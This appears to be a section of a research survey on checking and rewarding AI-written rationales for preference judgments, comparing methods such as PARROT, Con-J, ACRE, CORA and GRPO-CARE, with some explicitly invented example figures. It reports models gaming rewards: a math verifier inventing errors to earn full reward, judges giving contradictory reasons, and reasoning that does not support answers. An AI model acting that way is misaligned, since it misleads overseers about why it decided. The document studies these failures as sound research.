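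This is an inference from the format. Wang and colleagues do not report a check without the scores and winners, or count how many accepted rationales are vacuous. Few are probably as empty as this one, because the prompt asks for a detailed comparison of each aspect and a capable model will usually mention something in the pictures. Rationales that make a specific remark on one aspect and use stock phrases for the others seem more likely.

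The filter removes rationales that are vague about the verdict, but not those that are vague only about the reasons. The vague reject that Wang and colleagues give as an example favored neither picture, so it doesn't show that the filter catches missing reasons. "B is of higher overall quality" is just as vague about the reasons and would pass.

How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the student. When RationalRewards trains an image generator, only its scores are used, so a student with sensible scores and empty justifications could still work. It would be much less useful for rewriting a user's request after a poor first picture, because "the other edit is better" doesn't identify a fault to correct. Empty rationales could also distort the single-image examples, where the teacher gets the accepted rationale as a hint. If the hint contains only a verdict, it shows which picture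 won but not what to look for, and the teacher may raise or lower the score to match.

### Controls for a consistency check

A developer can test how informative a pass rate is by changing what the judge sees. The table lists five conditions, with invented results for 1,000 pairs whose labels several people have confirmed. The judge always sees the user's instruction and may answer A, B or a tie.

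| Condition | What the judge sees | Labels recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | Both pictures | 70% |
| Rationale only | The full rationale | 96% |
| Both | Both pictures and the full rationale | 97% |
| Masked | The rationale without verdict words, scores or winners | 78% |
| Vacuous | A text that names the winner and gives no reason | 98% |

The judge scores 96% with the full rationale but slightly higher with the vacuous text, so the 96% doesn't show that the rationale gives reasons. The 27-point gain from adding the rationale to the pictures doesn't show this either, since a bare verdict could produce it too. The 78% after masking is more useful because, with the verdict gone, the judge must be getting the label from descriptions such as "A also removes the notebook" together with the instruction to leave everything else alone.

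This reading is safe only if the masking works. Jiang and colleagues warn that blanking out words can leave clues. In English, the word "not" follows an auxiliary verb, so a blank there may give away a negation. In their early experiments, models learned to exploit such patterns. PARROT's scores and winners are on separate lines, so a program can delete those lines from every rationale in the same way. Phrases like "B is better" inside the justifications and the summary are harder to remove. Another model could rewrite them as plain descriptions, without seeing the label. The developer should then mask the vacuous texts the same way. These should have nothing informative left, so the judge should nearly always return a tie. If it still recovers many labels, the masking has left a clue.

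Masking can also remove too much. "The shadow in B looks more realistic" is both a comparison that favors B and a reason to prefer it, and a strict rewriter might delete it. A rationale that fails after masking may still have given reasons, so someone should read a sample of the failures.

A rationale can contribute most on the pairs that the judge gets wrong or calls a tie when it sees only the pictures. In the invented results, there are 300 such pairs out of 1,000. A developer could show the judge those pictures again with the masked rationale and count how many answers change to the recorded label. Poché and colleagues similarly recommend emphasizing cases that a simulator can't get right just by solving the task. They also advise using several simulators and reporting each one's results separately. The same advice applies to judges here, because one judge may rely on scores that another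 ignores.

The filter could also use the masked version instead of the full rationale. The developer would keep a rationale only if the judge recovered the label without seeing the scores, winners and verdict words, and would then train the student on the original, unmasked text. At the invented rates, this would cut the accepted pairs from 960 to 780 per thousand. Some of the 180 lost pairs would have had good reasons that the masking damaged.

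## Whether the reasons given are true

If the label can still be recovered from a rationale after masking, the rationale must contain some kind of reason, but that reason can be false. PARROT's judge is not given the pictures, so it can check whether the text implies a verdict but not whether the text describes the two edits correctly.

Suppose the teacher fails to detect the missing notebook in the desk photograph. It has been given the label B and must produce a reason against A, so it writes, "The glass in A has a crack down one side, while the glass in B is intact." Neither glass is cracked. The judge answers B because the rationale describes a fault only in A. This matches the label, so the rationale passes. Masking would not prevent this, because the sentence is a specific description and contains no verdict.

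The table compares the crack with three other statements that a rationale might rest on. The label is B in every row.

| Main statement | True of the pictures? | Picture it favors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A has lost the notebook" | Yes | B | Kept |
| "A's glass has a crack" | No | B | Kept |
| "B's glass casts no shadow" | Yes | A | Discarded |
| "B's glass has a crack" | No | A | Discarded |

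The result depends only on which picture the statement favors. The check keeps an invented crack and discards an accurate remark about a shadow.

The false claim that the glass in edit A is cracked can cause problems later. A student trained on it learns to report faults that aren't there, and the teacher may mark A down for the same crack when it scores that edit alone. A request rewritten in response to the critique would ask for an intact glass but not for the missing notebook.

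### Which inventions the filter removes

Wang, Wei and colleagues write that the filter "rejects hallucinations". Their examples include a rationale with the false statement "Image B has distorted text". If the label is B, the statement counts against the preferred picture, so the judge probably answers A and the check discards the rationale. If the label is A, the same statement supports the label and the rationale passes. The filter can therefore catch only false statements that favor the non-preferred picture, and only when they outweigh the rest of the text.

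Their evidence comes only from rejected rationales. To learn how many inventions got through, they would have to inspect the accepted ones.

A teacher that knows the label will probably invent details that support it, so the check may miss many inventions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 rationales depend on an invented detail, and 160 of those details support the label. The check removes the other 40. If it keeps 720 rationales in total, as PARROT's did on average, the share that depends on an invented detail rises from 20% to 22%. The share falls only if invented reasons pass less often than true ones. They might pass more often, since an invented crack points to a verdict more clearly than a real but faint difference in lighting.

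The same weakness has appeared in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that lists the errors in a proof and then scores it. Its developers rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores, but noticed that it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the errors. They added a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed errors exist and whether they justify the score. PARROT's check covers only the second question.

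### Giving the judge the pictures

A judge with the pictures could look for the crack. But if the developer asks only which edit is better, the judge may take the input-only shortcut and answer B without looking at the glass. The developer needs to ask about the statements themselves, for example whether the glass in A has a crack.

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, studied systems in which one model answers a question from a set of passages and writes a rationale, and a verifier then decides whether the passages support the result. For 400 questions that each require several facts, they kept the passages and the answer fixed and changed only the rationale. They swapped a name, date or place, made the rationale point to a different answer, or, as a control, reworded it without changing its meaning.

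The verifier always had the passages, so it could have checked every corrupted fact. It caught one rationale in which Fiorello La Guardia was mayor of Chicago instead of New York. It accepted another that placed a company's headquarters in New York City instead of Santa Monica, apparently because the answer was still correct.

Corrupting the rationale changed the verifier's judgment on 34 to 55% of questions when the verifier was told to check the rationale, and on 10 to 22% when it was asked only about the answer. Rewording the rationale changed the judgment on at most 4%. For 100 of the questions, Zhang and Wu also asked the verifier about the answer and the rationale separately. The table shows how often the verifier approved.

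| Question to the verifier | Original rationale | Swapped fact | Different answer implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the whole output supported? | 100% | 66% | 65% |
| Is the rationale true to the passages? | 100% | 12% | 11% |

When a single question covered both the answer and the rationale, the verifier often accepted a false rationale because the answer was correct. The same verifier rejected nearly nine out of ten corrupted rationales when asked about the rationale separately. This is probably the most useful result here for anyone building a filter, because the change takes almost no extra work.

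The results also depended on the verifier. Corruption changed 75 to 77% of judgments with a Qwen model, 28% with a Claude model, and 2 to 8% with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Zhang and Wu suggest that DeepSeek-R1 may judge support from the passages and largely ignore the rationale. A more capable judge could therefore be a worse filter for rationales, unless the developer asks it about them directly.

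People confirmed that the main verifier was usually wrong when it accepted a corrupted rationale. In a sample of 48 corrupted rationales, 42 actually contained an error, and the verifier had accepted 16 of those 42. An annotator who could not see the verifier's judgments reviewed ten corrupted outputs that it had accepted, and either rejected or marked as unclear nine of the ten.

Zhang and Wu also audited 100 unaltered rationales. They found no problem in 66, and 11 had the kind of error they were looking for, a conflict with the evidence or the answer. They call these 11 unfaithful, but these are grounding errors, since the audit compared the text only with the passages and the answer. Most of the rest were correct answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. Eight of the 11 errors came from the 34 rationales for MuSiQue, a dataset with questions of up to four steps, and three came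 from the 66 rationales for other datasets. The rate for PARROT could be higher or lower, because its teacher describes pictures, which it often misjudges, with the answer already in its prompt.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

The corruption tests are easier than checking PARROT's rationales. A swapped city contradicts a passage that the verifier can easily read. A teacher's error, however, may come from misinterpreting a picture, and PARROT uses the same model as teacher and judge. If the teacher mistook a reflection for a crack, the judge may well make the same mistake.

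In the earlier example, 160 inventions passed. A judge that sees the pictures and catches 80% of these inventions would leave 32. But if half of the 160 are misreadings that the judge shares, it would miss all 80 of those and 16 of the other 80, leaving 96. A judge from another model family would help wherever its mistakes are different. It would help less with the blind spots that Wang, Wei and colleagues concede, such as detailed physics, if most current models have them.

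A specialized vision program might make more independent mistakes. Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned RationalRewards further so that it describes where a fault is. A detector called GroundingDINO then finds the region, and a program called SAM outlines it. They use this to illustrate critiques, but a developer could also use it as a filter, treating a reported crack as suspect if the detector cannot find it. A false report could still pass, because the detector might draw a box around the whole glass. To check whether an object such as the notebook is missing, the developer would instead need to look for it in the source photograph and then in each edit.

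### Follow-up questions

Two methods from question-answering research try to separate good rationales from bad ones among those that lead to the right answer. Neither requires reasons written by people.

*Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) presents a method called CREST. A model writes 16 rationales for each multiple-choice question and uses each one to choose an answer. It then uses the same rationale to answer follow-up questions about whether each option is correct. With a vague rationale, the model may choose the right option but also accept a wrong one.

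A question with $F$ options has $F$ follow-up questions. CREST keeps a rationale if it leads to the right original answer and to at least $F - t$ right follow-up answers, where $t$ is a tolerance that the developer sets. With five options and a tolerance of one, a rationale can lead to one wrong follow-up answer and still be kept. A second training stage then teaches the model to prefer rationales that did better on the original and follow-up questions.

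Across two models and three datasets, the filter improved accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points over keeping every rationale with a right answer. With the second stage, the gain was 0.7 to 5.1 points. But models fine-tuned on the answers alone beat CREST in four of the six comparisons, once by 12 points. The follow-up questions seem to select better rationales, but the results don't show that rationales are the best way to raise accuracy.

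CREST tests whether a rationale supports the answer and rules out the alternatives, but a false rationale can do both. The method is also of little use for preference pairs, because asking whether A is the better edit and whether B is the better edit just repeats the original question. Follow-up questions about the contents of the pictures would be more useful, but the label doesn't include the answers.

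### Comparing rationales with the same answer

Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, measured how often a right answer comes with a bad rationale. Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, answered 59% of StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions correctly. GPT-4, given the relevant facts for each question, judged only 19% of the rationales for those correct answers to be valid. Its judgments agreed moderately well with the researchers' on a sample of 100. Current models do much better, but the result supports the warning from Zelikman and colleagues about questions with only two answers.

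The REPS method runs a knockout tournament. The model produces eight solutions with the correct answer and compares them in pairs, choosing the rationale that is more factual and logical. It makes each comparison five times, alternating the order, and the majority decides. The winner becomes a positive example for training a verifier. Since all eight solutions give the same answer, the comparison has to depend on something in the text other than the verdict.

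To test the verifiers, Kawabata and Sugawara gave them five solutions to each question. One had a correct answer and a valid rationale, two had a correct answer and an invalid rationale, and two had an incorrect answer and an invalid rationale. A verifier choosing at random would pick the solution with the valid rationale 20% of the time.

| Dataset | Valid rationale chosen, ordinary verifier | Valid rationale chosen, REPS | Answer accuracy, ordinary verifier | Answer accuracy, REPS |
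|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 38.9% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.0% | 40.9% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| StrategyQA | 30.1% | 39.0% | 67.1% | 67.3% |

The REPS verifiers were clearly better at recognizing valid rationales but only slightly better at finding correct answers. The answer figures come from a separate test on ordinary sets of five solutions. So for PARROT, good agreement with human labels is weak evidence that the student's reasons are true.

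Larger tournaments and more votes per match made the selection worse. The winning rationales became longer, and the trained verifiers chose valid ones less often. The model is mildly biased toward long texts, and each extra round is another chance for that bias to affect which rationale wins.

PARROT's teacher could write several rationales for each pair, and a judge that sees the pictures could choose among them. Because all of them would support the label, the judge could focus on which describes the edits best. But a tournament always selects a winner, so if all eight rationales mention the crack, one of them will still enter the training set.

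### Matching a judge's reasons to human ones

Human reasons provide a standard that doesn't come from the model itself. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues, a different group from PARROT's, built a test set from HelpSteer3, a collection in which experts explained their preferences between chatbot replies. GPT-5 split each explanation into atomic reasons, which are single, specific criticisms that overlap as little as possible. It dropped vague remarks such as "overall poor" and merged duplicates. The test set has 1,000 comparisons with an average of 4.4 reasons each.

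The judge under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict. Another model matches these reasons to the human reasons and scores each match between 0 and 1, with 0 for a criticism that is missing, contradicted or too general to locate the problem. Each of the judge's reasons can count for only one human reason, so a broad complaint can't cover the whole list. The judge's score for a comparison is the total divided by the number of human reasons, and its rationale consistency is the average score over all comparisons.

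In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and a message telling people to play in advance. The experts preferred reply B to reply A. They noted that A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B omitted the message. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The rationale from o3 included a character count and mentioned the missing name, and it matched three of the experts' four reasons. The rationale from o3-mini listed B's "Under 100 Characters" label and its emoji as strengths, and it matched none of the four.

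The same difference appeared across the test set. The two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy but clearly different consistency. The best of the 19 models, all now superseded, scored only about 0.4. Replacing the model doing the matching hardly changed the scores, which shows that the matching is stable but not that it is correct.

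Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and these tests don't measure whether a model is pretending.

### Rewarding the reasons and the verdict together

For training, they turned the comparison into a reward. It uses average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list:

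$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \times I(k)$$

$|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons. $I(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of matches among the first $k$ reasons. The final reward is this score multiplied by $R_{\text{outcome}}$, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose people gave two reasons about the desk, that A lost the notebook and that B's glass has no shadow. A judge lists both, along with the invented crack. If the crack comes first, the matches are in positions two and three, and the average precision is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58. If the crack comes second, the average precision is 0.83, and if it comes last, 1. An invented reason therefore lowers the reward when the judge lists it before a matching one, but not when the judge adds it at the end.

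The product gives no reward if the verdict is wrong or if none of the reasons match. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which compares a verifier's list of errors in a proof with experts' annotations, is more lenient. It gives 1 point for an exact match, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor one, and nothing if the verifier is wrong about whether the proof is correct.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards together. With 80% of the weight on the reasons, the sum gave slightly better accuracy than the product. But the judge's reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the product. The judge had apparently learned to earn the two rewards separately.

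The next table compares judges trained with the product and judges trained only on verdicts. The last two rows show how well a chatbot performed after training with each judge as its reward model.

| Test | Verdict only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 21% | 37% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 17% | 25% |
| Accuracy, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
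| Accuracy, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Chatbot, Arena Hard v2 creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Chatbot, Arena Hard v2 hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |

The seven-point gain in creative writing is well outside the margin of error, but the gain on hard prompts is not. Rewarding verdicts alone made the reasons worse than before training, when consistency was 25% on HelpSteer3 and 24% on creative writing. The share of reasons that cited concrete evidence fell from 94% to 45%, and remarks such as "Response B is more detailed" replaced them. With the combined reward, that share was 99%. However, these categories measure how specific a reason is, so "the glass in A has a crack" would count as specific even if it were false.

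Both judges agreed with the labels about equally often during training, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have missed the decline. PARROT's filter also selects by the label alone, but it does so once, on text from a fixed teacher, which creates much less pressure than repeated rewards. The concern is greater if a developer uses the check as a reward.

### How good are human reasons?

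Using human reasons as the standard assumes that they are complete and correct, and they often aren't. Someone who dislikes an edit may write down the first two faults and stop, so a judge that finds a third, real fault gets no credit for it. A score of 0.4 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well one expert's reasons match another's.

Experts can also be wrong. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. One expert complained that the first reply didn't point out the mistaken name, although it began with "Geoffrey Howe, not Geoffrey Hurd". The splitting step discarded an accurate comment about the reply because it conflicted with this complaint. It kept the criticism that the reply failed to refute the hypnosis claim. That criticism is debatable, because the reply explained that any such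 remark would have been a metaphor.

A deeper objection is that people also choose first and explain afterwards. Wang, Wei and colleagues compare their anchored teacher to experts who put evidence into words after forming a judgment. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this with 50 people who chose between AI replies. In 200 trials, the researchers switched the replies and presented the rejected one as the person's choice. Many people failed to notice, which psychologists call choice blindness. Some of them still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so the explanations weren't always made up to suit the switch. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people often construct a preference on the spot from contextual cues, in which case they may have no earlier reason to report.

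This is a strong objection to the claim that a judge whose reasons match a person's also thinks like a person. It matters much less for grounding, because the notebook is missing from edit A whether the person noticed that before choosing or while trying to justify the choice afterward. The gain on JudgeBench, where most questions have a checkable answer, also suggests that the experts' reasons contain information about quality.

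A developer who only wants to know whether rationales are true can avoid the problem by not asking people for reasons. People could instead look at the pictures, without seeing the label, and mark individual statements from accepted rationales as true or false. A random sample of 500 statements would estimate the share of false ones to within about four percentage points, which is enough to tell whether invented cracks are rare or common in the training data.

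## Other versions of the check, as filter and as reward

Other research groups also test whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer. Their methods differ in what a model sees on the second attempt, what changes between the two attempts, and how the result is used. PARROT uses the result once, to choose training data from a fixed teacher. Most of the newer methods use it as a reward, so the model that writes the reasoning keeps changing in response to the check.

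### Con-J: filtering by the stated verdict

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained a judge called Con-J to compare two answers to the same question. A 7-billion-parameter language model first writes eight judgments of each pair, each with a rationale and a verdict. Because all eight verdicts are sometimes the same, the model also judges the pair with hints, one naming the preferred answer and one naming the other. Training then raises the probability of judgments whose verdict matches the human label relative to those whose verdict doesn't.

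Con-J does not use a second query to check a judgment. A judgment written under the correct hint counts as good if its verdict repeats the hint, much as in STaR. Con-J's use of the wrong hint is more original. The bad arguments the model writes under it serve as examples of what to avoid, whereas in PARROT a model's ability to argue for either side is a liability.

The table shows how often different versions agreed with human labels on three sets of commercial data.

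| Training | Text creation | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Imitating good judgments only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Good against bad, no hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Good against bad, with hints (Con-J) | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Reward model that returns only a number | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |

Imitation alone hardly helped. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model that imitates good judgments may learn mostly the wording they share, since "answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" and its reverse are both good judgments for different pairs. PARROT's student also learns by imitation and did improve, but it learns from a much larger teacher.

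In another experiment, they padded the preferred answers in part of the math data with repetition. When more than a third of the data had this bias, a judge trained with rationales did better on a test with the bias reversed than one trained on verdicts alone. Rationales may therefore help keep a model from learning to favor length instead of accuracy.

The Con-J paper also tested the trained judge with something close to PARROT's re-query. The same model before training, a weaker judge, made more accurate choices when it could read Con-J's rationales. However, a rationale that only named the better answer might have helped just as much.

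GPT-4o rated the rationales at five points in training. As the judge, Con-J, became more accurate, its rationales became more correct but matched its verdicts less well. One example compares two answers to a problem about how many meters of a 2,000-meter line soldiers must build per day. The first answer contains an arithmetic error, and Con-J rightly prefers the second. But its rationale describes the first as "straightforward and accurate" and never mentions the error.

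### Accuracy up, agreement down

The same mismatch appears in reinforcement learning, where a model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A common version, GRPO, judges each attempt against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and training makes that attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, perhaps with a small bonus for the correct format. The reasoning affects the reward only through the answer.

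In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model this way on questions about the next step in filmed household tasks. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 52.3% on videos like those in training, but GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning supported the answer in only 57.9% of cases. In one case the model reasoned that the next step should be to move a golf ball to the tee, then answered that it was to hit the ball.

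Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that agreement fell after training, from 85.2% to 81.3% on a math benchmark and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a video benchmark. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 points in math and 0.4 on video, though it dropped by half a point on MMVU.

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined about 719,000 responses from different stages of training. Mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer persisted throughout training and often became more common. In these cases, the model's answer was right more often than the one its reasoning pointed to.

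The decline occurs only in some cases. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used a test that resembles the masked version of PARROT's. They deleted the exact words of the answer from the reasoning, then asked a second model for the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning passed if the two replies matched. After training on answers alone, the score fell on 17 of 40 text tasks. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

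A theoretical argument also supports rewarding answers alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a 2025 paper, proves that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. The effect depends on the gap between the two rates, so it is probably weaker for preference pairs, which are easy to guess, than for questions with many possible answers.

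In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a related difference in geometry. Training improved accuracy by 12.0 points when the model had to produce its own answer, but by only 5.6 points when it chose from a list.

### Shuffling the answer options

In ACRE, the remedy from Huang and colleagues, the model reasons about a multiple-choice question and answers it. ACRE then shuffles the options and prompts the model again with the same picture and reasoning, and the model writes only a new answer.

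Suppose the question is which object, besides the mug, edit A removed from the desk. The options are (A) lamp, (B) pen, (C) notebook and (D) phone. After shuffling, they are (A) notebook, (B) phone, (C) lamp and (D) pen. The last column is the consistency bonus plus 1 if the first answer is correct.

| Reasoning | First answer | Second answer | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A notebook lay beside the mug, and now there is bare wood." | C, notebook | A, notebook | 1 | 2 |
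| "Comparing the pictures, the answer is (C)." | C, notebook | C, lamp | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| "The desk looks darker, so the lamp is gone." | A, lamp | C, lamp | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "The answer must be (B)." | B, pen | B, phone | 0 | 0 |

The bonus is also 0.9 if the first answer is wrong and the second is right. These values worked best of those Huang and colleagues tried. In the second row, a rationale that gives no reason loses only 0.1, but GRPO can magnify that difference. If three attempts in a group earn 2 and the fourth earns 1.9, $A_i$ is 0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth.

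Compared with training on answers alone, ACRE raised agreement from 81.3% to 87.5% on the math benchmark and from 79.7% to 82.8% on MMVU. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 points on math and 2.2 points on video. The video gain may be somewhat overstated, because most of it came from MMVU, which Huang and colleagues had also used to choose the bonus values. The second query added 24% to the training time.

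Shuffling the answer options catches reasoning that gives away the answer by its letter. It doesn't catch "The answer is the notebook", which also gives no reason, and the model can still pass by looking at the picture again and solving the question afresh. With preference pairs, swapping the letters of the two edits would make "B is better" point to the wrong picture, but it would do the same to a specific observation such as "A removes the notebook". The rationales would therefore have to describe the pictures without using the letters.

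### Resampling, and a classifier for agreement

Self-consistency sampling, the method of Wang, Xu and colleagues, cuts off the end of the reasoning, adds slight noise to the picture and lets the model finish again several times. If $N$ continuations give $|\mathcal{A}|$ different answers, the bonus is

$$r_{\text{con}} = \frac{c\,(N-|\mathcal{A}|)}{N}$$

where $c$ sets its size. Four identical answers earn $0.75c$, and four different ones earn nothing. The assumption is that sound reasoning always leads to the same place, while a guess after bad reasoning varies. The bonus itself ignores whether the answers are right, and a separate reward covers that.

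Adding the bonus to one training algorithm raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 57.8% to 65.5%. Without the bonus, that algorithm had done worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and the gains with three other algorithms were only 0.9 to 2.0 points. People also checked the reasoning behind 100 correct answers from each benchmark. The rate of faulty reasoning fell from 25.0 to 21.2 per hundred, with a drop on every benchmark. But this comparison is with the model before any reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

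CORA, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses a small classifier instead of generating a second answer. The classifier reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and estimates the probability that they agree. It was trained on about 90,000 examples labeled by GPT-5 and classifies 87% of test cases correctly, but only 81% of those in math. *OS-Oracle*, a 2025 paper on models that judge actions on a computer screen, uses a similar reward because its judge model sometimes wrote reasons for approving an action and then rejected it.

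The table shows accuracy and then the share of mismatches for a 7-billion-parameter model, both in percent.

| Benchmark | Answer reward only | CORA | Rewards simply added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 77.8 / 8.1 | 78.2 / 7.4 | 76.1 / 1.2 |
| MathVision | 13.0 / 15.8 | 17.0 / 8.3 | 14.1 / 10.6 |
| MathVista | 67.9 / 9.9 | 69.3 / 6.5 | 68.1 / 0.5 |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1 / 16.3 | 76.6 / 3.4 | 75.3 / 0.6 |
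| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3 / 12.5 | 31.8 / 2.5 | 30.8 / 3.3 |

CORA improves accuracy and reduces mismatches on every benchmark, though most of the accuracy gains are small. Results for smaller models were mixed. A 2-billion-parameter model became less accurate on MathVision and its mismatches increased, perhaps because its reasoning was too poor for agreement to be very informative.

The last column shows results from adding the same two rewards before applying the GRPO formula. Mismatches nearly disappear on three benchmarks, but accuracy is lower than with CORA on all five, and lower than with the answer reward alone on three. Cao and colleagues explain this by the same effect as in the ACRE example. Late in training, most attempts at a question are equally right or wrong, so differences in agreement dominate the formula. CORA avoids this by applying the formula to each reward separately and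 giving agreement less weight.

### Rewarding the probability of the answer

A graded version of the check replaces pass or fail with a probability. *RLPR* (2025) rewards reasoning by how probable it makes a reference answer. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of giving the right answer after one text and 55% after another. If it samples one answer after each, both texts may well earn a reward of 1, whereas using the probabilities directly gives them 0.9 and 0.55. Repeated sampling would give the same rewards on average, so the two methods have the same objective for questions with one correct form of answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) makes this argument and adds that using the probability directly is less noisy.

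The first term of PARROT's bound uses the logarithm of this probability, so the probability keeps information that a pass-or-fail result discards.

GRPO-CARE uses the probability more cautiously. For each correct answer, a slowly changing copy of the model takes the question, the video and the reasoning, and calculates how likely the answer is. The result is capped at 0.95. An attempt gets a fixed bonus if its capped probability is no more than 0.01 below the group's average. For example, four correct attempts with probabilities of 0.99, 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60 count as 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. The threshold is 0.815, so only the first two get the bonus, and it is the same for both. Chen and colleagues added the cap to discourage the model from producing artificially high probabilities.

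They also tested a reward that closely resembles PARROT's check. The slow copy takes the reasoning and the video as input and generates its own answer, and the reasoning gets a bonus if that answer is right. PARROT's printed prompt doesn't include the video.

| Reward | Accuracy, familiar settings | Accuracy, new settings | Accuracy, new settings and tasks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
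| Answer only, no drift penalty | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| With re-query bonus | 55.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| With capped probability bonus | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

The full method improved agreement by 24.5 points, but about half of that gain came from removing the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The re-query bonus produced the highest agreement, but accuracy was slightly lower than with no bonus. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of sampling a new answer.

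High agreement also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, published in October 2026, includes a blind human audit of 100 problems that four small models had all solved. The reasoning was spurious in 32% of cases after training on answers alone and in 27% with GRPO-CARE, a difference that could be due to chance. With the paper's own method, which rewards agreement among separate attempts, the rate was 18%.

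### Training on rationales written for a label

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup much like PARROT's. The task was to decide whether an image is persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". Teacher models saw the image, the message and the human label, and wrote rationales from several perspectives. Students from four model families then learned to write a rationale followed by a decision. The study did not use a re-query to filter the rationales.

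The researchers measured whether the rationales were grounded in the image and consistent with the student's decision. They also measured sensitivity by using an image editor to weaken the evidence that a rationale cited, then checking whether the student's confidence in its decision fell.

Students trained on the rationales had the highest average consistency, about 9 points above the untrained models and 7 points above models rewarded only for correct decisions. Their average groundedness was also the highest, at 79.3%, compared with 61.5% and 67.6% respectively. But the untrained models had the highest sensitivity, possibly because the teachers had to cite varied evidence, so the students learned to mention details that mattered little to their decisions. Lee and colleagues caution that none of these measures can establish which reasons a decision depended on.

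The teachers' rationales are especially relevant to PARROT. In samples from the training data, 98 to 100% were consistent with the label, but only 80 to 86% were grounded. A consistency check would therefore have kept nearly all the ungrounded rationales. Their true share is probably somewhat lower than the 14 to 20% these figures imply, because the automatic judge of groundedness was stricter than human judges.

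Unlike PARROT, this study also includes students trained on the same labels without rationales. Their accuracy was similar to that of students trained with rationales, ranging from 0.4 points higher to 3.6 points lower. On this task, then, training on rationales improved what the students wrote more than it improved their decisions.

### Why a majority vote is a different test

A developer can also ask a model the same question many times and accept the most common answer. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method to train judges without human labels. The judge compares two replies eight times, and each verdict counts as +1 for B or −1 for A. If B wins five to three, the average is 0.25. The program then adds the average of the labels it inferred in earlier rounds. If that earlier average is −0.5, the total is −0.25 and the new label is A. Training then rewards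 the judge for verdicts that match the new label.

With ConsistRM, an 8-billion-parameter judge improved from 70.9% to 73.5% on average across five benchmarks, compared with 72.5% after reinforcement learning on human labels. But a vote measures only how stable the verdict is. A judge that always prefers the longer reply will vote for it unanimously, even when the shorter one is better. Liang and colleagues note this danger of spurious consensus. ConsistRM also gives a small bonus to rationales that resemble one another, but it never tests whether a reader could recover the verdict from them.

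*Be Consistent!* (2026) rewards a model for giving consistent answers to logically equivalent questions. This is also a test of stability, and the paper acknowledges that consistent answers can still be wrong.

| Method | Input to the second step | What changes | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARROT | Instruction and rationale | Label and pictures withheld | Filter |
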